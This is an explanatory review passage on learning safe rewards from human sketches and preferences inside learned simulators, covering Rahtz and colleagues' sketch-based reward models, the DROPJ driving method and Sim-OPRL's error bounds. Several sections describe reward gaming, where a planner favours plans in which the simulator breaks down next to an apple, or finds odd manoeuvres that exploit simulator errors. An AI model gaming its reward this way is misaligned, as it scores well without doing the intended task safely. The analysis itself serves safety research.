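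### Learning about a fall from safe recordings

The simulator had learned partly from recordings of the contractors' accidents, so the agent might have needed those accidents to learn about the danger. To check, the researchers removed every recording that contained an unsafe state, trained new simulators, collected new sketches of the clips these simulators generated, and trained new reward models. In both variants, the resulting agents were about as safe as before.

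This matters a great deal for a method meant to avoid accidents. The method seems to work because the danger zone starts before the point where an accident would happen. Careful contractors still walk near the edge and look over it, so the simulator can draw the edge accurately even if it has never learned what a fall looks like. The user scores those pictures −10 and the planner then turns away from the edge, so it hardly matters what the simulator would draw beyond it.

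The result depends on near-unsafe states that a user can recognise. A cliff and a red block provide such states, but the porcelain cup above a stone floor provides almost none. Rahtz and colleagues suggest that a robot carrying the cup might stay safe by keeping to well-scored behaviour, with the gripper closed. They add that this won't always work, because the blocks in their own arenas were on the way to the apples and the agent had to learn to avoid them. Keeping to well-scored behaviour also doesn't help if that behaviour is riskier than the simulator predicts, as with the fast grip in the earlier example.

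### Shimmering apples and the many meanings of zero

Besides misplacing blocks, the simulator made apples appear and disappear as the agent moved, and long sequences sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. These faults affected both the planning and the sketches. The contractors' instructions said that blur and distortion were normal and not to worry about them. If an apple vanished as the agent approached, the contractor should draw 0. If it came back when the agent moved away, the contractor should treat it as a new apple. An apple that was partly missing, see-through or too dark to make out counted as absent.

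These rules are reasonable for getting usable sketches from a poor simulator. But they required contractors to accept events that could not happen in the real arena, and contractors had no way to record an objection in the sketch. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether contractors would have noticed simulator errors without a warning, or how often they noticed errors but still drew the curve as instructed.

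The rules also used 0 to mean that there was no apple, that there might be one, or that the contractor couldn't tell what was happening. The reward model received single frames with their heights, so it learned the same value for a blank wall and for a jumble of colours. That value is correct for the wall, but the jumble might stand for an apple or a fall, and scoring it 0 treats it as harmless.

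Suppose an imagined plan takes the agent over the edge. The edge is clearly visible for 5 steps, which score −1 each. Then the picture becomes unrecognizable, and the remaining 60 steps score 0. Ignoring the small discount for later steps, the plan loses 5 points, when it would have lost 65 if the fall had stayed recognizable. Ten steps near an apple, at 0.5 each, would cancel the 5-point loss, so the plan would no longer look bad. The picture is most likely to become unrecognizable where the simulator has the fewest recordings, which is beyond the edge if the contractors were careful.

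Combined with the bonus, the rule could give a faulty simulation a high score. If the scene dissolves while the agent is next to an apple, the predicted reward falls from above 0.7 to about 0 within a few steps, which triggers the extra 100 points. A shimmering apple could have the same effect by disappearing at the right moment. The planner would then favour plans in which the simulator breaks down next to an apple. This form of model exploitation depends on the contractor having followed the instructions correctly. Rahtz and colleagues don't list it among the failures they observed, though they saw predicted rewards fluctuate as apples shimmered.

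Counting doubtful apples as absent has a more predictable effect. A faint apple in a clip is often a real one that the simulator has drawn badly, and the rule trains the reward model to give such apples no value, so the agent may pass them by. However, the reward model scores only the simulator's images, even after deployment, so it is at least trained on the kind of blur it will have to score.

Once a contractor has drawn 0, nobody can tell which meaning they intended. Letting contractors mark frames as unreadable would have separated these cases. The designer could then have left unreadable frames out of the training data or made the planner avoid them.

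### Nobody measured agreement

Only one contractor is listed for each round, so there were no overlapping answers, and Rahtz and colleagues give no figure for agreement between raters. They also do not report whether a contractor who saw the same clip twice would have drawn the same curve.

In sketches of real video, Cabi and colleagues found that annotators agreed well on which moments in a recording were better than others, but often disagreed on the overall scale of the curve. They therefore trained their reward model only on which of two frames in the same recording was sketched higher and on whether each frame showed success. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) likewise treat people's ratings of whole trajectories as an order and not as exact amounts.

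Rahtz and colleagues trained their reward model to reproduce the exact heights of the contractors' curves, and the bonus made those heights matter even more. Suppose two contractors watch the agent approach an apple and eat it, and they draw curves of the same shape except that one peaks at 7.5 and the other at 6.5. A method that uses only the order of the heights learns the same thing from both. Under the bonus rule, the planner adds 100 points if the reward model has learned the first curve and predicts 0.75, but adds nothing if it has learned the second and predicts 0.65.

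The researchers saw this problem in practice when reward models gave values that were slightly off, so the bonus failed to trigger. They attribute the variation between sketches partly to how diligent the contractors were, but mostly to the difficulty of judging distances consistently, which the blurry pictures made worse. The instructions asked contractors to give a height the same meaning in every video, which is hard when the apples are only a few dozen blurry pixels across.

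The researchers also corrected sketches after the contractors had submitted them. They trained a small reward model, looked at the sketches it fitted worst, fixed those with errors, and repeated the process until they found no more problems. This is a good way to catch a curve that someone has drawn upside down, but it is less useful against a mistake that a contractor makes every time, because the reward model learns the mistake and fits those sketches well. The final agent learned from the corrected sketches, so without a count of the corrections, its performance is weak evidence of how reliable the contractors' original sketches were.

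### Certifying the agent without running it

Rahtz and colleagues' simulators were not coherent or accurate enough for vetting a finished agent. An episode could run to 900 steps, but the simulators had been trained on predictions of at most 150. They were good enough for choosing the next actions, because the planner needed only 100 steps at a time and could start again from a real image.

The researchers also tried checking the parts separately. They measured the reward model's error on sketches it had not trained on, but this predicted the agent's performance poorly because the test sketches came from random and optimised clips, while the deployed agent went to different places. The sketched heights were also unreliable, and inaccurate sketches can't be used to distinguish a good reward model from a bad one. The researchers then tried to make a better test set by playing easy approaches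 to an apple inside the simulator and sketching them carefully themselves, but gave up because doing this for all six arenas would have taken too long.

In the end they chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the real environment and seeing which did best, which they say would not be possible in a real-world application. The unsafe events they report for training are all contractors' mistakes, so the count excludes any falls by agents during this tuning. The figures for R2D2 presumably leave out its tuning runs too, so the comparison may still be fair, but neither total is the full number of accidents it took to get a working agent.

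The evidence that the final agent was safe also came from running it. For each arena, the researchers trained three reward models and tested each for 500 episodes, or 1,500 per arena. Planning took about 15 minutes for each 15-second episode, even with 50 machines. In a game, this testing uses only computing time, but a real robot could have an accident in any of the 1,500 episodes.

The most informative check was to explore the simulator by hand. Researchers started from a recorded picture, steered with the keyboard and watched a graph of the predicted reward. They could try actions that the recordings might not cover, such as walking off the cliff backwards, and see whether the reward model responded to the apple behind the gate while the gate was closed. They could also start where a deployed agent had failed. If the agent had stopped short of an apple, they could walk the rest of the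 way and see whether the picture broke down or the predicted reward failed to rise.

Rahtz and colleagues also looked at the plans the agent had considered and rejected. In one episode, the agent saw an apple but turned round and walked away. One of its imagined plans had led to the apple, but the reward model had not responded to it. The simulator had predicted a good route, so in this case the fault was in the reward model. They suspect that the simulator's poor pictures caused most such faults, but they could not separate that cause from the difficulty of sketching exact values.

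Exploring by hand was the most informative check short of deployment, but it was too slow for comparing many versions of a reward model. Even with better images, it would still require someone at the keyboard who knows how the real arena behaves. The researchers had built the arena themselves and could run it whenever they were unsure.

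## Users who drive inside the simulator and then compare clips

Rahtz and colleagues steered through their simulator by hand to find out why a finished agent had failed. In DROPJ, a method from Kazantzidis and colleagues, the user steers at the start instead. The user drives an imagined car for a few minutes, then compares short clips from those drives and says whether each one is safe. Driving replaces the slow search for informative clips and lets the user feel how the simulator responds. However, the clips can show only what the user thought of trying.

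### MoP-RL takes its clips from the planner

Liu and colleagues had already replaced labels with comparisons in MoP-RL. Its planner imagines a batch of random action sequences, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, draws a new batch that resembles them, and repeats. MoP-RL saves clips from this process and picks the pairs whose answers should reveal most about the user's reward. Clips from the later rounds show what the current reward model rates highly. If they show a car heading for a ditch, the user can correct the mistake straight away.

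MoP-RL can also train the reward model before the user has compared any clips. A program learns to imitate a few demonstrations, then acts inside the simulator with varying amounts of random action mixed in. The method assumes that of two runs, the one with more random action is worse, so it can label the pair without asking the user.

MoP-RL's queries are safe, but the rest of its process may not be. Its agent acts in the real environment while still learning, and the data for its simulator come from random actions or from an agent that seeks out unfamiliar states. Either could be dangerous near a cliff. DROPJ starts from existing recordings, and the user answers all the queries before the agent acts. Kazantzidis and colleagues' main objection to MoP-RL is the time it takes, since the user has to stay available while the planner generates new clips.

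### From recordings to a deployed car

The experiments use Car Racing, which Reddy and colleagues used to test ReQueST, and a harder version with potholes and other cars. "Real" here means the original game. DROPJ has four steps.

1. The researchers played the game and recorded 600 episodes of 1,000 steps each. On these they trained a simulator of much the same design as ReQueST's, which compresses each picture into 32 numbers.
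2. The user drove inside this simulator with the same arrow keys as in the game. Ten drives of about 30 seconds were enough, and they included deliberate trips onto the grass.
3. A program cut clips of 20 steps from the drives and showed them in random pairs. The user said whether each clip was safe and, if both were, which was better. A button let the user skip unclear pairs.
4. The car drove in the real game by model predictive control, with a choice of 15 action sequences of 15 steps each and a new plan every 4 steps.

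Kazantzidis and colleagues call the safety questions justifications because they record why the user rejected a clip. The idea began in *How to Train Your Agent* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2022), where a person had to answer questions about individual actions while the agent was running.

### Why a program could not answer the questions

Kazantzidis and colleagues argue that simulated answers would not work here, because the real game's reward function does not correspond to imagined states. The game stores the car's position and the patches of track it has already visited, and awards points when the car reaches a new patch. An imagined state contains only the compressed picture and the network's memory, so the game's rule cannot be applied to it. Even a person can barely see the patches in the imagined pictures. When labelling single steps, the user had to use the accelerator and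 the approaching bends to infer that the car had reached a new patch.

According to Kazantzidis and colleagues, the simulated user in the original ReQueST experiments was itself a reward model, trained on many real demonstrations. Such a model can score any picture, but because it learned from real ones, it may misjudge imagined ones, especially those the simulator has drawn badly. Its answers are therefore not guaranteed to be correct, unlike answers taken from the game's own rules.

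### The users were the researchers

According to the description of Kazantzidis's dataset, *Data for 'Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications'* (2025), the data came from the paper's authors, who collected them between May and September 2024. One labeller's answers trained the main models, and a second labeller later repeated all the DROPJ queries on the plain track.

The experiments easily met the assumption that the user understands the domain, because the team giving the feedback had played hundreds of real episodes, built the simulator and written the rules for answering. Someone who knows how to drive but has never seen this simulator might do worse, and the experiments do not measure by how much.

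| | Plain track | Potholes | Potholes and cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded episodes | 600 | 600 | 800 |
| Simulator training on one graphics processor | 10 hours | 33 hours | 42 hours |
| Driving in the simulator | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Comparisons | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Time spent comparing | 66 minutes | 144 minutes | 227 minutes |

The safety questions added less than a second to each comparison on the plain track, but the number of comparisons tripled, from 500 to 1,500, partly because the harder tracks produced more faulty clips that the user had to skip. Recording the 600 real episodes would also have taken five hours if each took about as long as an imagined one.

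### Driven clips saved a lot of waiting

Kazantzidis and colleagues isolated the effect of driving by keeping ReQueST's step-by-step labels and changing only the source of the clips. ReQueST's optimiser took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to compose one 50-step clip. ReQueST's best model used 75 clips, so the user waited about 242 minutes for them, and labelling took another 102 minutes. When the user produced the clips by driving in the simulator, the best model took 5 minutes of driving and 61 minutes of labelling.

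The evidence that driven clips also produce a better driver is much weaker. The average return (the total reward in an episode) was higher with driven clips at every number of labels. But when the best models from each method were compared, a one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.06 for the return, and there was no difference in how often the car touched the grass. In the conference version, *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues called the improvement in performance significant. In the abstract of the extended version, they write only that driving "can also improve" performance, which fits the evidence better, but they still call the improvement significant in the conclusion.

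Driven clips scored 25.64 on a measure of diversity, against 14.38 for optimised ones. The measure only compares states within each clip, so a set of near-identical clips could still score well. A map of all the states is more informative. The driven clips covered it broadly, while the optimised clips formed tight clusters but reached a few regions that the driver missed.

Kazantzidis and colleagues did not test clips of random driving. Such clips might rarely show the relevant events, since very few random clips from Rahtz and colleagues' arena showed the agent eating an apple. A driver who wants an example of leaving the road can steer off it. In DROPJ, 428 pairs received an answer from at least one of the two labellers, and 325 of these (76%) included an unsafe clip.

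### Comparisons did better than labels, with other changes

After 20 minutes of answering, comparisons led to a considerably higher return than labels, even though both used driven clips. One likely reason is that, when comparing, the user only had to decide which car had got further and did not have to guess whether a car had touched a new patch.

However, the two kinds of feedback were also used with different clip lengths, reward networks and planning horizons. With ReQueST's usual label values, the reward for one new patch offset the penalty for ten steps on the grass. The researchers varied the weight of safety in DROPJ but kept these label values fixed. The experiment shows that the full comparison method works better than the full label method in this game, but some of the advantage may come from the label values the designer chose.

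### How a safety reason changes training

In ordinary preference learning, the training target is 1 if the user prefers the first clip, 0 if the user prefers the second, and 0.5 for a tie. DROPJ keeps 1 and 0 when exactly one clip is unsafe. If both are safe, it uses 0.75 and 0.25 instead. If both are unsafe, the target is 0.5, however far each car strays from the road.

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred clip a predicted probability $p$ and the target is $\mu$. With the usual training loss, the gradient step on the difference between the two clips' total predicted rewards is proportional to $\mu - p$. At $p = 0.5$, a safety preference (target 1) therefore produces a step twice as large as an ordinary one (target 0.75), because the errors are 0.5 and 0.25.

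The target also determines where the push stops. In the Bradley-Terry formula, $p$ equals $\mu$ when the totals differ by

$$R_A - R_B = \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

The difference is 1.10 for $\mu = 0.75$ and 2.20 for $\mu = 0.9$. For $\mu = 1$ no finite difference is large enough, so it keeps growing until training ends. An ordinary target of 0.75 therefore limits how much better a fast clip can be than a slow one, but the penalty for grass has no such limit.

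Kazantzidis and colleagues tried 16 combinations of the two weights on the plain track. These six show the pattern:

| Ordinary weight | Safety weight | Average return | Steps on grass or kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1,986 | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2,097 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 2,423 | 6.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 1,332 | 11.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1,014 | 19.2% |
| 1 | 0.75 | −689 | 78.8% |

With both weights at 1, the safety reasons have no effect and the method reduces to plain preferences with ties. Lowering the ordinary weight to 0.75 made the car slow down for bends and stay on the road, but reduced the return by about 13%. An agent that learned by trial and error from the game's true rewards reached a return of about 2,800 and spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

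Each figure comes from only ten episodes. If the car left the road in a quarter of all episodes, it would still stay on the road in all ten about 6% of the time. Like Rahtz and colleagues, the researchers found good settings by running cars in the real environment, and with the worst weights in the table the car spent most of its time off the road. Someone training a real vehicle would need another way to choose settings.

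### More pressure during training does not guarantee safety

Kazantzidis and colleagues state a theorem that reward models trained with safety reasons prioritise safe behaviour over other objectives. Their proof is that safety targets lie further from 0.5 than ordinary ones and so produce larger errors when the model is uncertain. The claim about errors is right, but it is not enough to show that the trained model will put safety first.

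The errors change as the model learns. A safety pair that the model already predicts at 0.9 has an error of 0.1, less than the 0.25 error of an ordinary pair predicted at 0.5. Each kind's total effect on training also depends on its number of pairs. Safety pairs were plentiful here because the driver kept leaving the road on purpose, but a more cautious driver would have supplied fewer.

On the plain track, the car spent 11.7% of its steps on the grass with weights of 0.75 and 0.9, which meet the theorem's condition that safety should weigh more. It spent only 6.3% there with both weights at 1, which do not meet the condition. Giving safety the larger weight was evidently not enough. The safety weight had to be 1, probably because any lower target limits the penalty for leaving the road.

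Results on the harder track support the same point. Kazantzidis and colleagues measured the share of potholes and cars that the agent hit out of those it passed, and plotted these rates without giving exact figures. Lowering the ordinary weight from 1 to 0.75 reduced collisions with cars but increased the rates for grass and potholes. The researchers explain that the ordinary preferences also contained safety information, because the user had marked down clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle, even if the clip ended before the car reached it.

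Even a reward model that ranks safety correctly can only score what the simulator predicts. Suppose it scores a fast line through a bend 1.1 points above a slow one and subtracts 4 points for leaving the road. The fast line then has the higher expected score whenever the predicted chance of leaving the road is below 27%. If the simulator predicts 5% and the true chance is 40%, the planner chooses the fast line and averages half a point less than it would on the slow one. Doubling the penalty to 8 points lowers the threshold to 14%, but the planner still chooses the fast line because the predicted chance is still 5%.

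### Choosing between grass, potholes and cars

For the harder track, the designer gives each hazard its own weight, and the most serious one in a pair sets the target. If a car crosses the grass and hits another car, only the collision counts.

The weights worked as intended in several tests. With grass at 1 and potholes at 0.95, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. With the weights swapped, it avoided nearly all the potholes but steered so far around them that it sometimes drove onto the grass. When the researchers added other cars and lowered only the grass weight, to 0.98, the agent hit very few potholes and no cars.

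But road hazards can affect each other. Lowering the weight for cars to 0.98 also raised the pothole rate slightly, because collisions pushed the agent into nearby potholes. The user's answers can rank the hazards correctly without capturing how one accident leads to another. Capturing that link depends on the simulator and on whether a 20-step clip is long enough to show both accidents.

### Where two labellers disagreed

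The second labeller went through the same 600 pairs as the first. At least one of them skipped 210 pairs (35%). Where both answered, they disagreed on 6 of the 293 pairs that included an unsafe clip (2%) and on 22 of the 97 pairs in which both clips were safe (23%).

The 2% leaves out the clips that were hardest to judge. In another 32 pairs with an unsafe clip, one labeller answered and the other skipped, sometimes because they disagreed about whether the simulator's fault was too serious for the clip to be judged.

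The second labeller's answers produced a car with an average return of 2,086 and no steps on the grass, nearly the same result as the first labeller's, but it drove slightly closer to the edge of the road. Kazantzidis and colleagues think this was because the second labeller had mostly called borderline clips safe, while the first had called them unsafe or skipped them. If so, a small difference in how two people judged imagined clips affected how the car drove in the real game.

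The researchers also corrupted answers on purpose. DROPJ still performed well when they changed 60% of the answers to pairs with two safe clips, where a change can only move the target between 0.25 and 0.75. Errors about unsafe clips were far more damaging. The method was somewhat robust with up to 10% of those answers wrong and broke down after 15%. The two labellers disagreed much less often than that, but they had the same rules and the same clips, so their agreement does little to rule out shared mistakes.

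### When was the simulator good enough?

Kazantzidis and colleagues call a simulator sufficiently good if it captures the environment well enough to support planning during deployment. Taken literally, this definition can't be tested until the car is on the road. In practice, they measured prediction error on held-out recordings and stopped collecting data at 600 episodes, when more data no longer brought much improvement. They also judged the imagined images by eye.

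This shows that more of the same recordings would not have helped this network much. The remaining errors could still be harmful, because a bad mistake in a rare situation may barely change an average over all predictions.

A further test suggests that high prediction error also did not reliably mean poor driving. The team trained one simulator on only 25 recordings and another on only 10, then repeated the imagined drives and the comparisons. With 25 recordings, the simulator could barely draw a bend, yet the real car still took bends well and DROPJ lost little of its performance. With 10, planning failed. The harder tracks normally needed more recordings.

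The car could do well with poor pictures because the reward model had apparently learned a simple rule that grey is road and green is grass. Changing either colour alone made little difference, but performance fell sharply when both changed. The reward model had therefore learned partly about colour from a user who was judging whether the car was safe. On roads with familiar colours, the car coped with wider roads and with driving the track in reverse. On narrower roads, DROPJ's car tried to stay on the road even where it barely fitted. It usually did the same on very sharp bends, even if it had to stop.

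### What a driver notices and what a driver misses

Users who drive in the simulator know which keys they pressed, so they can tell when the car responds wrongly. If they brake and the car doesn't slow down, they know it is a fault, while a viewer who didn't see the key press might think the driver chose not to brake. The users here had also driven the real game with the same keys, which should have helped them notice such faults.

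DROPJ makes little use of this knowledge. The driver cannot mark a moment when the car responded wrongly, and the skip button comes later, when the user sees a short clip out of context. A driver may also adapt to the simulator without noticing, for example by braking earlier because the imagined car slides more. Kazantzidis and colleagues did not measure what users learned from driving, so the value of driving as a check on the simulator is still unknown.

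In Robohub's *Interactive world simulator for robot policy training and evaluation*, developers report that real robots completed tasks after learning only from demonstrations inside a simulator. Those robots imitate what the person did, whereas DROPJ uses the drives only for comparisons. It therefore needs bad driving as well as good, and the user has to think of ways driving can go wrong.

Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that the regions their driver missed were probably rare situations that the agent need not prioritise. That argument is reasonable when the goal is a high score in a racing game, but weak when safety is at stake, because a rare situation can be fatal. They also make a better suggestion, which is to train the reward model on driven clips first and then run a few rounds of ReQueST's optimiser to look for gaps.

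Those extra rounds would also let users catch reward hacking before deployment, as they can in ReQueST and MoP-RL, where they see clips of what the current reward model favours. DROPJ lacks this check because all its clips come from a person's driving and the user finishes answering before the final reward model exists. A planner may find a strange manoeuvre that no human driver would have thought to try and that scores well, perhaps by relying on a simulator error.

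The driver also depends on what the recordings contain. Kazantzidis and colleagues say these should include past failures or controlled unsafe behaviour, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers or a robot dropping plastic cups. Without them, a user can still steer off the imagined road, but the simulator has no recorded examples from which to predict what happens next. The researchers report zero unsafe states during DROPJ's training, which is correct for the agent but leaves out the times they drove onto the grass to make the recordings.

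Rahtz and colleagues managed without recordings of accidents because the edge of a cliff is visible before anyone falls. Kazantzidis and colleagues view catastrophic states similarly and would treat being close to the cliff as unsafe. For less visible dangers, the recordings need to include safer substitutes, which may behave differently from the dangers they replace. The grass in Car Racing was the same in the recordings and the final test, so the experiments did not show whether a simulator trained on foam barriers can predict what happens when a car hits a concrete one.

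## How simulator error and reward error add up: Sim-OPRL

In the experiments so far, an agent could do badly because of errors in the simulator or in the reward model, and the researchers often couldn't tell which. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024; revised in 2025 for the ICLR conference) gives an upper limit on how much each kind of error can reduce the agent's performance. It also presents Sim-OPRL, a method for choosing which imagined trajectories a user should compare.

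The DROPJ researchers could make whatever recordings they needed, but Pace and colleagues start from a fixed set made by others, such as treatment records from intensive care. Their method has no access to the environment before deployment. The recordings contain no rewards, but an expert can answer preference queries. The aim is to find a good policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) with as few queries as possible.

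Even an agent that knew the true rewards would usually fall short of the best policy, because it would have to plan with a simulator learned from those recordings. Pace and colleagues call this shortfall $\epsilon_T$ and use preference queries only to close the rest of the gap between the learned policy and the best one. The two kinds of error occasionally cancel. In an example from their appendix, a cautious planner that knows the rewards picks an action worth 0.4 over one worth 0.8, because its simulator is less certain about the better action. When the planner is also uncertain about the rewards, both actions have a worst-case value of 0, so it may pick the better one.

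### Choosing the pair

In 2022, Shin, Dragan and Brown proposed OPRL, a simple way to choose queries. It shows the user pairs of recorded trajectories, chosen either at random or because an ensemble of reward models disagrees about them. In the version that Pace and colleagues tested, the agent uses the simulator only afterwards, to work out its policy. Sim-OPRL also uses the simulator to create the queries.

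1. Five simulators learn from different random samples of the recordings. The largest disagreement between any two of them about what an action leads to, scaled by the largest possible reward, is the transition uncertainty $u_T$.
2. Five reward models learn from different samples of the answers so far. For each one, the program finds the policy that would be best if that reward model were right, after subtracting a penalty for transition uncertainty.
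3. Each of these policies runs ten times in the simulator. From the results, the program picks two trajectories, produced by different policies, whose ranking the reward models disagree about most.
4. The user says which trajectory is better, the reward models retrain, and the program returns to step 2.

Once the queries run out, the program looks for the policy with the highest total score in the simulator. The score for each step is the average prediction of the five reward models, minus two penalties: $\lambda_R$ times the reward models' largest disagreement, $u_R$, and $\lambda_T$ times the transition uncertainty. The two $\lambda$s control how cautious the policy is.

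Sim-OPRL looks for uncertainty about rewards and avoids uncertainty about transitions because the user's answers can reduce only the first. An answer helps when the reward models disagree about whether a fast lap is worth a close pass. But if the simulators disagree about whether the car would hit the barrier, the user's preference between two clips doesn't show which simulator is right. The agent can't test it in the real environment either, so a query there would probably be wasted. The final policy avoids both kinds of uncertainty because there are no more queries.

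A method that can act in the real environment should seek uncertain transitions rather than avoid them. PbOP, which Pace and colleagues adapted from theoretical work by Chen and colleagues, adds transition uncertainty as a bonus because visiting unfamiliar places improves its simulator.

ReQueST also looked for disagreement between reward models, but Sim-OPRL looks for it only in the trajectories of policies that might still be the best. If the reward models disagree about whether a ditch is worse than a river, and every candidate policy avoids both, Sim-OPRL collects no feedback on that question. Its caution about transitions can fail, though, because five simulators trained on overlapping recordings can all make the same mistake, and $u_T$ is then small even though their predictions are wrong.

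### The limit for recorded queries

The paper's Theorem 5.1 applies to OPRL, whose queries come from the recordings. With high probability,

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\underbrace{H R_{\max}\,C_T\sqrt{\frac{c_T L_T}{N_o}}}_{\text{transition term}}\;+\;\underbrace{2\alpha\kappa\,C_R\sqrt{\frac{c_R L_R}{N_p}}}_{\text{reward term}}$$

The left side is the average total reward that the agent loses by following its learned policy $\hat\pi$ instead of the best policy $\pi^*$.

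| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $N_o$, $N_p$ | Number of recorded transitions and number of preferences |
| $C_T$, $C_R$ | How poorly the recordings cover the best policy, for learning transitions and for learning rewards |
| $H$, $R_{\max}$ | Steps in an episode and the largest possible total reward |
| $\alpha$ | 1 for random pairs, and 1 or less for pairs chosen by disagreement |
| $\kappa$ | How hard it is to infer differences in reward from the answers |
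| $c_T$, $c_R$ | Fixed constants |
| $L_T$, $L_R$ | Logarithms that grow with the flexibility of the models and the confidence required |

Quadrupling the number of preferences halves the reward term, apart from slow growth in $L_R$, and leaves the transition term unchanged. Suppose the best policy scores 100, the transition term is 10, and the reward term is 20 after 100 preferences. The agent then scores at most 30 points below the best policy. This maximum loss falls to 20 points with 400 preferences and 15 with 1,600, but no number of preferences brings it below 10.

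A poor simulator therefore makes each preference less useful. To guarantee a loss of at most $\epsilon$, the preferences must reduce the reward term to $\epsilon-\epsilon_T$, so the number required grows as $1/(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2$. For a target loss of 20, the agent above needs 400 preferences. It would need 1,600 if its transition term were 15, and 40,000 if it were 19.

$C_T$ compares the simulator's error on the states and actions of the best policy with its error on the recordings. It can't exceed the largest ratio, over all pairs of state and action, of how often the pair occurs under the best policy to how often it occurs in the recordings. If the best policy spends 20% of its time in a situation that makes up 1% of the recordings, the ratio for that situation is 20. If $C_T$ were 20 instead of 1, it would take 400 times as many recordings to compensate, because the term falls only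 with the square root of $N_o$. If the recordings never show a state and action that the best policy needs, the theorem may guarantee nothing.

$C_R$ plays the same part for preferences. It compares the uncertainty about how the best policy's trajectories rank with the average uncertainty about recorded pairs. Pace and colleagues take much of their proof from *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They also take from it the finding that $C_R$ can be very large because a preference concerns a whole trajectory. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the person in the recordings makes the right choice at each step half the time. Half the recordings then contain the right choice at any given step, but on average only one in 1,024 contains all ten.

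The value of $\kappa$ can also be large. When one trajectory is 5 points better than another, the preference formula predicts that the user picks it 99.3% of the time, and a further point hardly changes the answers. With $R_{\max}=5$, $\kappa$ is about 150, so the bound is better for seeing how the loss changes with more data than for predicting its size.

### The limit for imagined queries

Theorem 6.1 gives the corresponding limit for Sim-OPRL:

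$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;H R_{\max}\,C_T\sqrt{\frac{c_T L_T}{N_o}}\;+\;2\kappa\sqrt{\frac{c_R L_R}{N_p}}$$

The transition term is the same, so the recordings still have to cover the states and actions of the best policy. The reward term no longer includes the factor $\alpha C_R$, so the recordings don't have to contain trajectories suitable for comparison. The simulator can assemble those trajectories from separate recorded steps.

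The proof works because Sim-OPRL asks about the candidate policies themselves. As long as the true reward is consistent with the answers, the candidates include the best policy the simulator can support. Sim-OPRL queries the pair of candidates with the greatest uncertainty, so the uncertainty about this best policy can't be greater than that of the queried pair. Answers that reduce the uncertainty about the queried pairs therefore reduce it for the best policy too.

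Both theorems assume that the models can represent the true transitions and rewards, and that the uncertainty estimates contain them. In practice, an ensemble of five networks replaces those estimates, and the researchers set the $\lambda$s by hand because nobody can calculate the values the theory prescribes.

### Query counts with a perfect judge

A program, rather than people, answered the queries in these experiments, computing each preference from the environment's own reward function. The reward function can apply directly to a state here because each state is a list of quantities, such as a position or a set of vital signs, rather than a compressed picture as in Car Racing.

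Pace and colleagues counted the preferences each method needed to get within 20 points of the target performance, on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures are averages over six runs.

| Environment | OPRL, pairs chosen by disagreement | Sim-OPRL | PbOP, with access to the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with five states | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld, 4 × 4 squares | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Maze of four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
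| HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment simulation | 642 | 225 | 75 |

OPRL with random pairs needed between 32 and 108 preferences in the first four environments.

Sim-OPRL needed the fewest queries of the methods without access to the environment, but its advantage varied a lot. In the gridworld, the maze and HalfCheetah, it needed 23% to 30% fewer queries than the better version of OPRL. In the sepsis simulation it needed 65% fewer, although those counts are less exact than they look. The program collected sepsis preferences in batches of 100, and PbOP's average of 75 queries is less than one batch, so the researchers must have interpolated or used smaller batches for some runs.

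The star environment shows where the largest saving came from. Four states surround a central one, and the 40 recordings follow only two routes, both through the same bad state. When the user compares two of these recordings, the penalty for that state appears in both totals and cancels out, so the answers reveal little about it. The simulator can join the start of one route to the end of the other to make a path that avoids the bad state, and a single comparison with that path reveals the penalty.

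In the gridworld, the highest reward, 20, is behind obstacles that the agent can't pass, and the best reward it can reach is 10. If the simulator gave even a small chance of getting through a wall, a planner that trusted it too much could pursue the 20. But the paper tests the effect of removing caution only in the star environment. Dropping the transition penalty from either the final policy or the choice of queries lowered performance there, as did choosing candidate policies without regard to reward uncertainty.

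Sim-OPRL's lead over the best recorded queries may have shrunk since these tests. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) searches recordings for queries more systematically than earlier methods and tries to keep the agent from relying too heavily on errors in the reward model. It reports strong performance with notably fewer queries than those methods.

### Better recordings helped more than better queries

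In the star environment, reaching the same performance took many more preferences when the simulator was trained on few recordings, as the bound predicts. OPRL followed a similar trend because its agent also plans in the simulator, even though its queries don't come from there.

They also trained on three sets of HalfCheetah recordings, made by a random policy, a mediocre one, and a mixture of mediocre and expert ones. Sim-OPRL needed 50, 36 and 30 preferences respectively. With 30 preferences, its performance was 49, 69 and 80, while OPRL with pairs chosen by disagreement reached 47, 63 and 72. Moving from the random recordings to the mixed ones therefore raised Sim-OPRL's performance by 31 points, whereas switching from OPRL to Sim-OPRL on the same recordings raised performance by 2 to 8 points.

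Recordings of good behavior can also have too little variety. When every recording in the star environment followed the best policy, they all showed the same sequence of states and actions, and both the simulator and the reward model learned poorly. The models were most accurate with more varied recordings. However, Pace and colleagues stress that the most accurate models overall did not necessarily give the best policy, because the models need to be accurate in the situations the best policy leads to. Kazantzidis and colleagues used average prediction error to decide when they had enough recordings, but it doesn't measure accuracy in those particular situations.

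### What a misled user would add

Both theorems assume that each answer follows the true reward of the trajectories shown, apart from the random errors that the Bradley-Terry formula allows. A later paper, *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), makes the same assumption in its analysis of preferences between recorded trajectories.

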